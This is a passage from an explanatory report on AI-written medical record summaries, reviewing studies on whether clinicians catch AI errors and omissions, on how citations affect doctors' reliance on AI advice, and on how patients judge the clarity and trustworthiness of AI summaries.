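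A trial that could detect a difference in serious errors would have to be much larger. Suppose 1% of doctors' own summaries contain an omission that causes moderate harm, and a hospital wants to know whether the AI tool doubles the rate to 2%. With the usual statistical standards (80% power and a 5% significance level), the number of summaries in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

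Stanford's unit would need more than two years to discharge 4,600 patients. The NHS could reach that number far sooner by introducing the tool at some hospitals before others and asking GPs who receive summaries from either group to report what is missing.

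## Whether clinicians catch the errors when they check

Nearly all hospitals that use AI summaries rely on clinicians to check and correct the text. Patients ask for this too, and doctors accept the blame if it fails. The safeguard can't work when clinicians don't read the notes, and even those who check may miss errors because of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people overlook problems that an automated system doesn't flag and act on wrong advice from it. A reader of a record summary can make both mistakes, by missing an omission and by accepting a fabrication.

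### Three minutes to edit

NYU Langone tested clinician review before it introduced Epic's tool for drafting hospital course summaries. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. The patients' own clinicians had already written a summary of each stay, and the tool wrote another using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

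Ten residents (doctors still in training) edited the summaries without knowing who had written them. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. Eight attending physicians, who supervise residents, then read the records and compared the edited versions, again without knowing who had written them. Two attendings judged each pair, which gave 200 comparisons.

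The residents changed an average of 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. These figures are the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version. After editing, the attendings still found false statements more often in the AI's summaries than in the physicians'.

| Which edited version was freer of false statements? | Comparisons |
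|---|---|
| The physicians' | 52 (26%) |
| No difference | 129 (64.5%) |
| The AI's | 19 (9.5%) |

In 43 of the 52 comparisons that favoured the physicians, the attendings thought the physician's version was only slightly better. They attributed many of the AI's errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. They also rated the AI's versions as more complete, and the overall scores were about equal.

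The errors in sequence probably arose because the tool summarised each note, combined the results into daily summaries, and wrote the final text from those. It worked in stages because the models couldn't take in the whole record, a workaround that newer models don't need. The order of events can matter a great deal, since bleeding that began after a patient started a blood thinner suggests a different cause from bleeding that began before. Nobody assessed how much harm the errors could have done.

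Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing as a sign that the AI's drafts were better, but it could also mean that the residents missed more of the AI's errors. The amount of editing doesn't show which explanation is right, because correcting "moderate" to "severe" changes a few characters, while deleting a harmless sentence about bunions changes dozens.

The study can't show what share of errors the residents caught, because nobody rated the summaries before the residents edited them. If the AI's drafts started with four errors each and the physicians' with two, and the residents removed half the errors from both, the AI's summaries would still have twice as many errors, even though the residents had checked both equally well. Automation bias would mean that the residents caught a smaller share of the AI's errors than of the physicians'.

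The residents also didn't know which summaries the AI had written, so any bias must have come from the text itself, unless they recognised its style. Polished writing could cause such a bias. Small told Becker's Hospital Review that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct, but the paper lists automation bias as only one of several possible causes, including the prompt and the study design.

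The three-minute limit may have made the residents miss more errors than they would in practice, though evidence from pathology on the effects of time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

### Drafts before and after review

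*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital that included the comparison missing from the NYU Langone study. Seventeen doctors wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six fictional eye patients. Eight doctors edited AI drafts and nine wrote from scratch. Specialists then rated these documents and the unedited AI drafts without knowing which was which.

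The unedited drafts were rated lowest in quality. The edited drafts were rated higher, and on most measures they were also better than documents doctors had written alone. Review therefore improved the drafts, though average ratings don't show how many errors remained. Doctors with drafts spent about a minute less on discharge summaries and nearly a minute more on referral letters than doctors without them, but neither difference was statistically significant. The department had helped to develop the tool.

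Reviewers may also differ in what they catch. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six doctors who edited that draft removed the invented treatment, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. One error is too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result is concerning for hospitals where junior doctors write most discharge summaries.

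The same audit found six omissions in the drafts. When the six doctors wrote notes on those patients by hand, they left out the same facts in 21 of 36 notes. The researchers conclude that the facts probably weren't critical to safety. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because doctors can also forget important facts.

### Looking for missing facts

Omissions are harder to find, even for clinicians who are looking for them. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians compare AI summaries with the original consultation transcripts and hospital records, highlight important facts missing from the summaries, and then edit the summaries. Working unaided, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review.

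A clinician in a normal clinic would probably find fewer omissions. The 50.4% also depends on what counts as an omission. The AI model GPT-5 decided this using a human-written summary as a guide, and the clinicians may have considered some of the missing facts unimportant. Even two clinicians who labelled omissions in the same documents didn't fully agree.

The CARE system highlights sentences in the source that seem important and missing from the summary. Reviews took no longer with CARE, and the share of omissions that either the clinicians or the software highlighted rose to 79.0%, which includes facts that the software highlighted but the clinician ignored. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, and that increase could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

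There is also no sign yet that the highlights led to better summaries. In an automated check of the edited versions, clinicians had repaired about as many omissions without CARE as with it. The system also marks false statements, but clinicians corrected those about equally often whether or not it had marked them. In a separate test on hospital course summaries, CARE had to highlight 62% of the sentences in the record to meet its target for omissions, which would save a doctor little effort compared with reading the notes.

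### Heart failure summaries with references

Source links could make review faster by showing the reader where each statement came from. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, tested an early version of this in Boston. GPT-4o extracted facts from a patient's recent notes using a fixed list of topics relevant to heart failure, such as heart function and past procedures. It then summarized the facts and listed the source notes at the end. The references gave each note's type and date, but readers couldn't click on them.

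Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients. They alternated between using the record alone and using the record with a summary.

| | With summary | Record alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 9.45 minutes | 10.30 minutes |
| Questions answered correctly | 86.7% | 88.1% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a modest saving. Still, all eight physicians said they were likely or very likely to use the summaries in practice, and seven thought using them would save time. Verma and colleagues suggest that summaries could be more useful on a real ward, where doctors get interrupted and return to the same chart several times a day.

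Physicians who had a summary answered 69.5% of the questions from it without opening the record, including 82.7% of those about heart procedures but only 27.6% of those about reasons not to give an ACE inhibitor, a common heart drug. To answer the ACE inhibitor questions from a summary, a doctor often has to assume that a problem it doesn't mention doesn't exist. The physicians seem to have understood this risk, but the questions prompted them to consider each fact, and a doctor reading a summary before a visit has no such prompts.

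At the other extreme, some physicians' comments suggested that even minor perceived inaccuracies led them to disregard the summaries entirely. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an automated system after seeing it make a mistake. Verma and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened, but they think it may help explain why the summaries saved so little time.

Errors tend to cluster, so finding one is a good reason to check the rest of a summary. Abandoning the summary altogether is harder to justify. The physicians answered correctly 88.0% of the time when they used only the summary and 86.4% when they used the record, so those who stopped using the summary probably gained little accuracy on average. However, they may have used the record for harder questions, which would make the summary look better than it was.

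No longer using AI summaries after small errors is also a poor safeguard, because readers react only to the errors they notice. A doctor might reject an otherwise sound summary over a wrong date, yet see nothing wrong with one that leaves out a cancer diagnosis.

### When a citation supports the wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows how citations can affect a doctor's willingness to disagree with an AI. In the experiment, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice clinical questions. After each answer, they saw the answer of an AI assistant called CORA and passages from textbooks and guidelines. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

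Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. To see when they should have listened to CORA, Chanda and colleagues used two measures of appropriate reliance:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the physician adopted the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the physician kept the right answer.

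Ideally, both would be 100%. The physicians scored about 64% on each, but the results differed greatly depending on whether they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice when wrong | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Resisted incorrect advice when right | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

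The physicians abandoned 17 correct answers for CORA's wrong ones, which is 2% of all 736 decisions but 35% of the 48 in which they could have made this mistake. The 7% in the pathology study is also a share of all assessments, so it can't be compared with the 35%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that research on their validity across fields is still limited.

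The citations may not have caused the whole difference. The researchers didn't assign convincing and unconvincing citations at random, and physicians judged them after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer plausible might have read the passages more generously. The figures for resisting wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. But *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off when an AI explained its advice with examples. People adopted more of its correct advice but resisted less of its incorrect advice.

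### Who gains from a convincing citation

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 decisions, and in each case one of them is right. If the AI is right in *A* of them, the percentages from the experiment give these numbers of correct final decisions:

No supporting citation: 0.34 × *A* + 0.92 × (100 − *A*)

Supporting citation: 0.77 × *A* + 0.35 × (100 − *A*)

The second total minus the first is *A* − 57, so convincing citations help if the AI is right in more than 57 of the 100 disagreements and harm if it is right in fewer.

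| | AI right in 80 | AI right in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions without a supporting citation | 46 | 69 |
| Correct decisions with one | 69 | 52 |
| Effect | 23 more correct | 17 fewer correct |

In the experiment, CORA was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements of this kind (78%), which is why physicians improved overall. But if a doctor were right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors were independent, the AI would be right in only about 31% of their disagreements, so convincing citations would make her decisions worse.

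The calculation assumes the citations caused the percentages seen in the experiment, and it counts every wrong decision equally. A hospital might reasonably worry more about a mistake the AI introduced than about one the doctor would have made anyway.

The experiment applies only partly to summaries. The physicians had committed to their own answer before they saw CORA's, whereas a doctor often reads a summary because she doesn't yet know the patient. Without an answer of her own to defend, she may be more likely to accept a false statement. But notes are often easier to check against than textbooks. It is simpler to see whether a note lists apixaban than to judge whether a passage about a skin disease supports a diagnosis.

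### Faster work at Duke

The best evidence that AI answers with citations can save time without lowering quality comes from Duke University's health system in North Carolina. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, tested an AI tool that searches a patient's record and links each claim to its source passage. Twenty clinicians and other staff did tasks such as preparing a case for a cancer meeting. Each worked on ten patients, five with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order. The researchers told them to verify their work when they used Scout.

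Average time per task fell from 9.67 to 6.03 minutes with Scout, a drop of 37.6%. Senior physicians who didn't know which method the participants had used rated accuracy 0.20 points higher with Scout on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval, −0.20 to 0.61). Scout was therefore noninferior by the trial's margin of half a point. They rated completeness 0.84 points higher with Scout.

Scout may have saved more time than the heart failure summaries because users could ask for exactly what a task required and open the source passage directly. The Duke trial was also larger, with 200 completed tasks. Its results should apply fairly well to summaries, since more than half of the 6,641 requests in a concurrent pilot were for summaries or broad chart review.

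But the trial measured the quality of the finished work, not how many of Scout's errors people caught. If Scout made few errors, users could have produced accurate work without checking much. The researchers manually reviewed its output for five patients and found only six unsupported claims among 187, two of which were true but lacked a proper citation. A less accurate tool with the same links might not do as well.

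Participants rated their own performance slightly worse with Scout, although the senior physicians didn't. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more confident about facts they have found themselves. If so, the links reassured participants less than reading the record did.

### Whether readers open the links

Citations can raise trust even when they are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 members of the public question a chatbot and rate their trust in its answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Those shown citations taken at random from other people's questions trusted the answers less than those shown relevant citations, but more than those shown none.

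Participants checked the citations for fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, and checking meant only hovering over the citation number to see the web address. They tended to check answers they trusted less. Doctors with a patient's safety at stake would probably check more often, but they have less time. If one of a summary's 20 statements is false, a doctor who opens two links at random has a 10% chance of picking the false one. She can improve the odds by starting with statements that would change the treatment.

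After the study of residents' editing, NYU Langone added links to its hospital course summaries so that doctors can check each fact against the original note. The links should help doctors catch pure fabrications, because no note supports them. Distortions are harder to catch. In the invented record of the 71-year-old woman, a link from "She had a TIA" would lead to a note about a possible TIA, and a doctor in a hurry might see "TIA" and miss "possible".

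A link can also lead to an outdated note that matches the summary. The Duke researchers found that Scout sometimes relied on old information that a more recent note contradicted. If an older note listed ramipril among the woman's medicines, a summary could list it as current and link to that note. The doctor would find the drug there and might check no further, although the GP had stopped it on 4 March. To catch the error, the doctor would have to open a note that the summary didn't cite.

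For this reason, links are most useful to a doctor who already doubts a particular statement and wants to check it quickly. They do little for a doctor who has no doubts, and may even make her less likely to look further. They also can't lead her to something the summary left out, such as the missed stroke clinic appointment.

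## Patients shown or given AI summaries

Patients have less to check an AI summary against than doctors do. Many can open their own notes, but according to 2 Minute Medicine, a publication that covers medical research, a lot of them have trouble understanding what they read. The patients who benefit most from a plain-language summary may therefore be the least able to tell whether it is right.

### What 275 Australians think of AI summaries

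Zhou and colleagues asked 275 adults in Australia, recruited through social media and the online panel Prolific, what they thought of AI in healthcare and showed them an example of its work. When asked early on how much they trusted healthcare AI in general, 45 people (16.4%) reported high or very high trust, 142 reported moderate trust, and 88 (32.0%) reported low or very low trust.

People who give that middle answer can hold quite different views. One participant had little trust in healthcare AI but trusted healthcare providers to choose ethical technology. Someone with that view might accept a summary from their own clinic but refuse the same summary from an app.

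Later in the survey, participants responded to statements about AI summaries and AI tools, including these:

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians should remain responsible for the accuracy of AI outputs | 90.9% | 8.0% | 1.1% |
| I would be more comfortable if my doctor reviewed AI summaries first | 88.0% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| AI summaries could save patients and carers time | 76.4% | 18.2% | 5.5% |
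| AI tools may omit or misrepresent important information | 75.6% | 19.3% | 5.1% |
| AI tools might produce inaccurate or fabricated information | 72.7% | 19.3% | 8.0% |
| I would use AI summaries if my doctor recommended them | 70.2% | 20.7% | 9.1% |
| I would prefer an AI summary to no summary | 68.4% | 19.3% | 12.4% |
| I am likely to consent to AI summaries in future | 64.4% | 23.3% | 12.4% |
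| AI summaries would help me understand my health information | 54.5% | 33.8% | 11.6% |
| Suspecting that AI wrote a summary would lower my trust in it | 42.2% | 33.1% | 24.7% |

Among participants, 75.6% thought AI tools may omit or misrepresent something, and 64.4% would probably consent to AI summaries. These figures add up to 140%, so at least 40% of participants would probably consent to summaries that they thought might be flawed. They may have expected a doctor to catch any mistakes, or thought a flawed summary was better than none.

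The 75.6% figure is less alarming than it looks, because respondents only had to agree that a summary "may" omit or misrepresent information. Most people would probably agree that a doctor's summary may omit something too, but Zhou and colleagues didn't ask about that. The statement also combines omission with misrepresentation, so the figure doesn't show how many people worry about missing facts in particular.

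The 88.0% who said they would be *more* comfortable if their doctor had reviewed the summary may include patients who would be comfortable either way. Their answers show that patients value review, but not how many would refuse a summary without it or what they think review achieves. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who looked for omissions unaided found only about half of them.

### Two summaries of one conversation

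Before they saw the statements in the table, participants read an extract from an invented consultation in which a doctor talks to Camila, who looks after her grandmother, Phoebe Smith, about Phoebe's recent hospital stay for an infection. They then read two summaries of about 50 words each, meant for the family to keep. GPT-4 had written Summary A and a practising GP had written Summary B, but Zhou and colleagues didn't tell participants which was which.

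| Question | Chose the AI's summary | Chose the GP's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Which better captures the key issues? | 195 (70.9%) | 80 (29.1%) |
| Which is more empathetic or patient-centred? | 170 (61.8%) | 105 (38.2%) |
| Which would you prefer to receive? | 195 (70.9%) | 80 (29.1%) |
| Which did AI write? | 148 (53.8%) | 127 (46.2%) |

The first three results are too lopsided to be chance, but the last one isn't. If all 275 participants had guessed the author by tossing a coin, the expected number of correct answers would be 137.5, with a standard deviation of:

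√(275 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8.3

The 148 correct guesses are 10.5 more than expected by chance, or 1.27 standard deviations. Random guessing would produce a split at least this uneven more than one time in five, so the result does not differ significantly from chance. The 95% interval for the share of correct guesses is about 48% to 60%, so a slight ability to tell the two apart is still possible.

Everyone judged the same two texts, so the result may depend on quirks of this pair and doesn't show that patients can't recognise AI writing in general. The GPs who rated summaries for Shemtob and colleagues identified the author almost 90% of the time, but they had longer texts and 60 summaries each to learn from. Patients who receive AI summaries regularly might also learn to spot them.

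### Tone, brevity and facts

Zhou and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices. On the empathy question, participants mostly cited tone. They described the AI's summary as warmer and less clinical, and liked that it used people's names. One noticed that the GP wrote that Phoebe "suffers from" dementia, while the AI wrote that she "has" it.

Participants gave more mixed reasons for their answers on key issues and preference. Some liked the AI's summary because it was "straight to the point", and others preferred the GP's because it had more detail. The researchers used software to group the comments by theme and don't report how many people gave each reason. Tone clearly influenced the choice, but the comments can't show how much of the 70.9% it accounts for.

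The two summaries also differ in what they include, which could explain part of the preference.

| Fact in the extract | AI's summary | GP's summary |
|---|---|---|
| An infection caused Phoebe's confusion | Yes | Yes |
| Camila makes medical decisions for her | Yes | No |
| Her dementia is severe | Yes | No |
| She is increasingly frail | Yes | No |
| The antibiotics worked | Yes | No |
| The doctor can arrange community services | No | No |

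The GP's extra details include Camila's age and that she and the doctor spoke by video, neither of which her family needs in writing. The GP also misspelled Camila's name and made two small grammatical errors. Participants could reasonably have preferred the AI's version for these reasons, without considering tone.

Still, the empathy result agrees with other research. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* pools studies of replies to patients and finds that raters scored AI replies about one standard deviation higher for empathy than physicians' replies. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random AI reply would score higher than a random physician's reply about 76% of the time. The 61.8% in the Australian survey is lower, perhaps because a short list of medical facts leaves less room for sympathy than a reply to a worried patient.

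Zhou, Ling and Hoda (2026) write in *How do patients feel about their doctor using AI scribes?*, a commentary on their survey, that wording affected whether people found a summary trustworthy. This is plausible, but none of the four questions about the two summaries asked about trust. The closest asked which summary people would prefer to receive, and a person can prefer the clearer of two texts without relying on either. Even if warm wording does increase trust, it is a poor reason to trust a summary, because a model can write just as warmly when it has the facts wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn developers against using signs of empathy to hide poor accuracy.

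### When patients suspect AI

Many participants seem to have minded AI authorship less than the 42.2% figure suggests. Of the 275, 195 preferred Summary A but only 127 thought a person had written it, so at least 68 preferred a summary they believed was the AI's. Zhou and colleagues also report that most of those who correctly attributed Summary A to AI still thought it captured the key issues better and was more empathetic.

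These participants may still have trusted it less. They also may not have thought about who wrote the summaries until after choosing one, because the authorship question appears to have come last. A better test would give everyone the same summary, tell a random half that AI wrote it, and ask both halves whether they would act on it.

Suspicion of AI can also reduce trust in summaries that doctors write themselves. Almost half of the participants attributed the GP's summary to AI. They had to pick one of the two, so many were probably guessing, but in their comments they associated AI with a template, a uniform structure and a lack of emotion. A busy doctor can easily write like that, so if patients know that some summaries come from AI but not which ones, they could lose trust in a doctor's terse but accurate summary.

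Labelling would prevent this confusion, and most American adults want providers to tell them when AI is used. In their commentary, Zhou and colleagues suggest a visible stamp to show that a clinician has signed off the summary. Patients would then know who was responsible for it, which nine in ten participants considered important. But the stamp would look the same whether the clinician had compared the summary with the notes or only read it through, so patients might trust some summaries more than they should.

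### What patients can't see

Neither summary mentions that the doctor could arrange community services, which may be the most useful information in the extract for someone looking after a frail grandmother. Participants could have noticed this omission because they had the extract. One praised the AI's summary for "omitting some unnecessary details". A reader without the extract could not tell whether the missing details were unnecessary.

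After a real consultation, a patient can check the summary against her memory, but this is unreliable because patients can forget almost half of the medical information they hear, according to the commentary. If a summary of her records omits a fact, she may never have known it, because it could come from a letter between doctors or a test result that nobody discussed with her.

The 71-year-old woman in the invented record could catch some errors in a summary but might miss others. If she once smoked, she would immediately spot a false claim that she never had. She also knows that she missed the stroke clinic, because she rang to ask for a new date. But she may not know that the emergency doctor wanted the clinic to see her within a week. A clear, friendly summary could say that a new appointment is on its way but leave out the deadline, which would probably reassure her when she ought to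 be ringing the clinic again.

### How far the Australian results go

The survey used one short extract and one pair of summaries, so a different GP or a longer consultation could have produced a different result. Everyone also saw the AI's summary first, which may have helped or hurt it. Models newer than GPT-4 may write more warmly, more accurately or both.

The participants were younger and better educated than most patients with long records. Two-thirds were under 45, and only 18 of the 275 were 65 or older. Seventy-one percent had a degree, including 38% with a postgraduate qualification. Most (94%) rated their technology skills as intermediate or advanced, and about half used AI outside healthcare at least once a day. Someone with dementia in the family or a dozen prescriptions might read the summaries quite differently.

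The participants also did not have to act on a summary. They chose between two accounts of a fictional grandmother and risked nothing by their choice, so the results describe preference and perceived quality better than trust.

### Plain-language letters before seeing a neurosurgeon

*Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials planned by researchers at Dresden's university hospital in Germany. An LLM rewrites documents such as referral letters and discharge summaries in everyday language, and neurosurgery patients receive the rewritten versions of their own documents before the consultation. One trial aimed to enrol 300 outpatients who were about to discuss treatment.

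The main outcomes were how patients rated the communication, how well they understood the information, and whether they felt the doctor supported their right to decide for themselves. The researchers also planned to measure how long the consultation lasted and how difficult the doctor found it. Trust in the AI text was not among these outcomes.

In November 2026, Xi reported in *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* that patients who received plain-language AI summaries said they had better interactions with their doctors. A few days later, Redacción Médica's *¿Merece la pena usar la IA para preparar al paciente* described a German study that found a modest gain in patient satisfaction and shorter consultations. Both articles probably refer to the Dresden research. The German study didn't assess patients' health.

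Even a clear gain in satisfaction would be weak evidence about AI itself, because patients know when they have received an explanation and might have been just as pleased with a nurse's leaflet. Hasani and colleagues also planned to have the AI texts medically validated. This is a sensible precaution and matches what the Australian participants wanted, but it means the trials test the AI text and the check together.

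A shorter consultation could be good if the patient arrives already knowing her diagnosis and the doctor can skip the basics. But it also leaves less time to discover that the summary left something out, and the consultation is the best chance to do so.

### Discharge summaries in plain language

Kumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could make discharge summaries easier to understand. According to a January 2026 report on the trial by 2 Minute Medicine, they chose a typical discharge summary for each of four conditions: heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each participant read two original summaries and two plain-language versions, assigned at random, then answered questions about them.

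| Outcome | Gain with the plain-language version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How well people felt they understood | 2.4 points | 2.15 to 2.71 |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 1.2 points | 1.09 to 1.26 |
| Confidence | 2.0 points | 1.82 to 2.13 |

If the score is the number of correct answers to the four multiple-choice questions, the share of correct answers rose by 30 percentage points, a large improvement. The confidence score is harder to interpret. It must combine several questions, because people answered on a three-point scale, where a single answer can change by at most two points.

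Confidence is also different from trust, because a reader may be sure that she has understood a summary and still doubt that it is correct. None of the reported outcomes measures trust or counts errors in GPT-4's versions. The multiple-choice questions could reveal an omission only if one of them happened to cover the missing fact.

Of the 1,039 people who enrolled, 486 (47%) didn't finish. Black participants and people without a bachelor's degree were more likely to drop out. Since each person who finished read both kinds of text, the dropouts don't make the comparison unfair, but they make it less certain that the result applies to everyone. The gains were larger for Black and Hispanic participants and for people who knew less about health, so the average gain might have been higher if more of them had stayed, but it could also have been lower if those who left found even the simpler text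 too difficult.

The researchers had chosen the prompts that gave the most readable and complete results, and participants read sample documents instead of their own. A hospital that ran thousands of real discharge summaries through one prompt would probably see smaller gains.

An Italian experiment suggests that standard discharge letters are hard to follow even for people training to work in hospitals. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, researchers compared a conventional letter with one that GPT-4 had written to be accessible. Among 341 adults recruited online, the median comprehension score was 4 with GPT-4's letter and 2 with the conventional one. Among 791 medical and nursing students in Turin, the medians were 4 and 3. The researchers assigned letters by whether a participant's age was odd or even, which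 isn't true randomisation but is unlikely to have created a difference this large.

Researchers in Munich gave cancer patients CT reports that an LLM had simplified (*A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification*, Radiology, 2025). The Technical University of Munich's *AI helps cancer patients better understand CT reports* (2025) reports that patients spent less time reading the simplified texts and rated them as easier to understand and more helpful. Faster reading is a benefit if the text is complete, but leaving out a finding would also shorten reading time.

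### Clearer text, similar trust

Three other studies did ask patients or members of the public about trust, and none told participants which text came from AI. Only the first two used documents from medical records.

In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients each read, in random order, a radiologist's report on an MRI scan of a perianal fistula (an abnormal channel near the anus) and an AI summary of it. Half read about a simple case and half about a complex one. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* used a similar design with a single report on a brain or spine scan.

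*No overall differences in breast cancer patients’ perception and comprehension* (2026) reports on 133 people with breast cancer in Croatia who read summaries of medical research on exercise and psychological support. Half received ChatGPT's versions and half received plain-language summaries by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence.

| Study | AI text compared with | Clarity or understanding | Trust |
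|---|---|---|---|
| Fistula MRI | Radiologist's report | AI's rated much higher | No significant difference in simple cases |
| Neuroradiology | Radiologist's report | AI's rated higher | AI's rated higher, on a score for "Tone and Trust" |
| Breast cancer | Cochrane's summary for patients | Equivalent | Equivalent |

The first two studies compared the AI's text with a report that one specialist had written for another. The neuroradiology researchers caution that the large effects they found should be tempered because the two versions had different audiences. In the Croatian study, both texts were written for patients, and the AI's version had no advantage in clarity. This suggests that patients in the other studies were responding to plain language. A person could also write plainly given enough time, but hospitals want AI to do it because their staff are short of time.

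The fistula study is the most informative about trust. Patients who read about a simple case rated the AI summary 1.19 points higher for both readability and comprehensibility, but their trust ratings for the two texts didn't differ significantly (p = 0.23). The paper's word "equivalent" is too strong, because that group had only 31 patients and the study could have missed a modest difference.

The Croatian researchers had better grounds for that word because they ran an equivalence test. A noninferiority test checks only that the AI's summaries are not much worse, while an equivalence test also checks that they are not much better. The researchers added the test after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test would be.

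The neuroradiology score for "Tone and Trust" combines the two, so it can't show whether a kinder tone makes patients trust a text more. The score could rise if patients found the simplified report friendlier but trusted it no more than the original. Separate questions about tone and trust would have shown whether they rose together.

Patients might trust an AI summary as much as the radiologist's report even if the summary left out half the findings, because they can't easily tell which findings matter. Researchers could test this by removing an important fact from some summaries and checking whether patients trust those summaries less.

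### Doctors judging on patients' behalf

At Stony Brook University in New York State, physicians compared AI and human discharge summaries for 60 past hospital stays. The study focused on long stays, so most were harder to summarise than usual. Spangler (2026), in *Study*, reports that the physicians preferred the AI summaries 95% of the time and found them easier to understand, use for follow-up care and communicate to patients and their carers.

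The researchers didn't ask patients, so the study provides no evidence about patients' trust, and the last of these judgements is a doctor's guess about what patients would follow. That guess may well be right, but doctors can badly misjudge patients' opinions, as clinicians in the Gallup poll did when asked how comfortable their patients were with AI.

It provides more useful evidence on errors. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, left out fewer clinically relevant facts than the doctors did. GPT-5.2 also did well with long stays, which makes it less likely that the AI in London succeeded because most patients there had stayed only a few days. The potential for harm did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary. Perhaps the extra facts the doctors omitted were mostly minor, or 60 cases were too few to detect a difference in serious errors.

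Rachel Wong, one of the researchers, told Newsday that the AI summarises in a way that "won't miss things", but her results show only that it made fewer omissions. Daniel Morgan, who had warned in the 2024 JAMA viewpoint that accuracy alone wasn't enough, called the study rigorous and thought commercial use could follow within six to 18 months.

### Patients who make their own summaries

The great majority of patients want more accessible medical information and are positive about using AI to provide it, according to a study by Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, reported by Wilman (2026) in *Onderzoek Erasmus MC*. If healthcare organisations don't offer this, patients often use AI to do it themselves.

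When a patient pastes a letter into a chatbot, no clinician reviews the summary, which is the arrangement the Australian participants liked least. In principle she can check the summary against the letter, but she may struggle to do so because she turned to the chatbot after finding the letter hard to understand.
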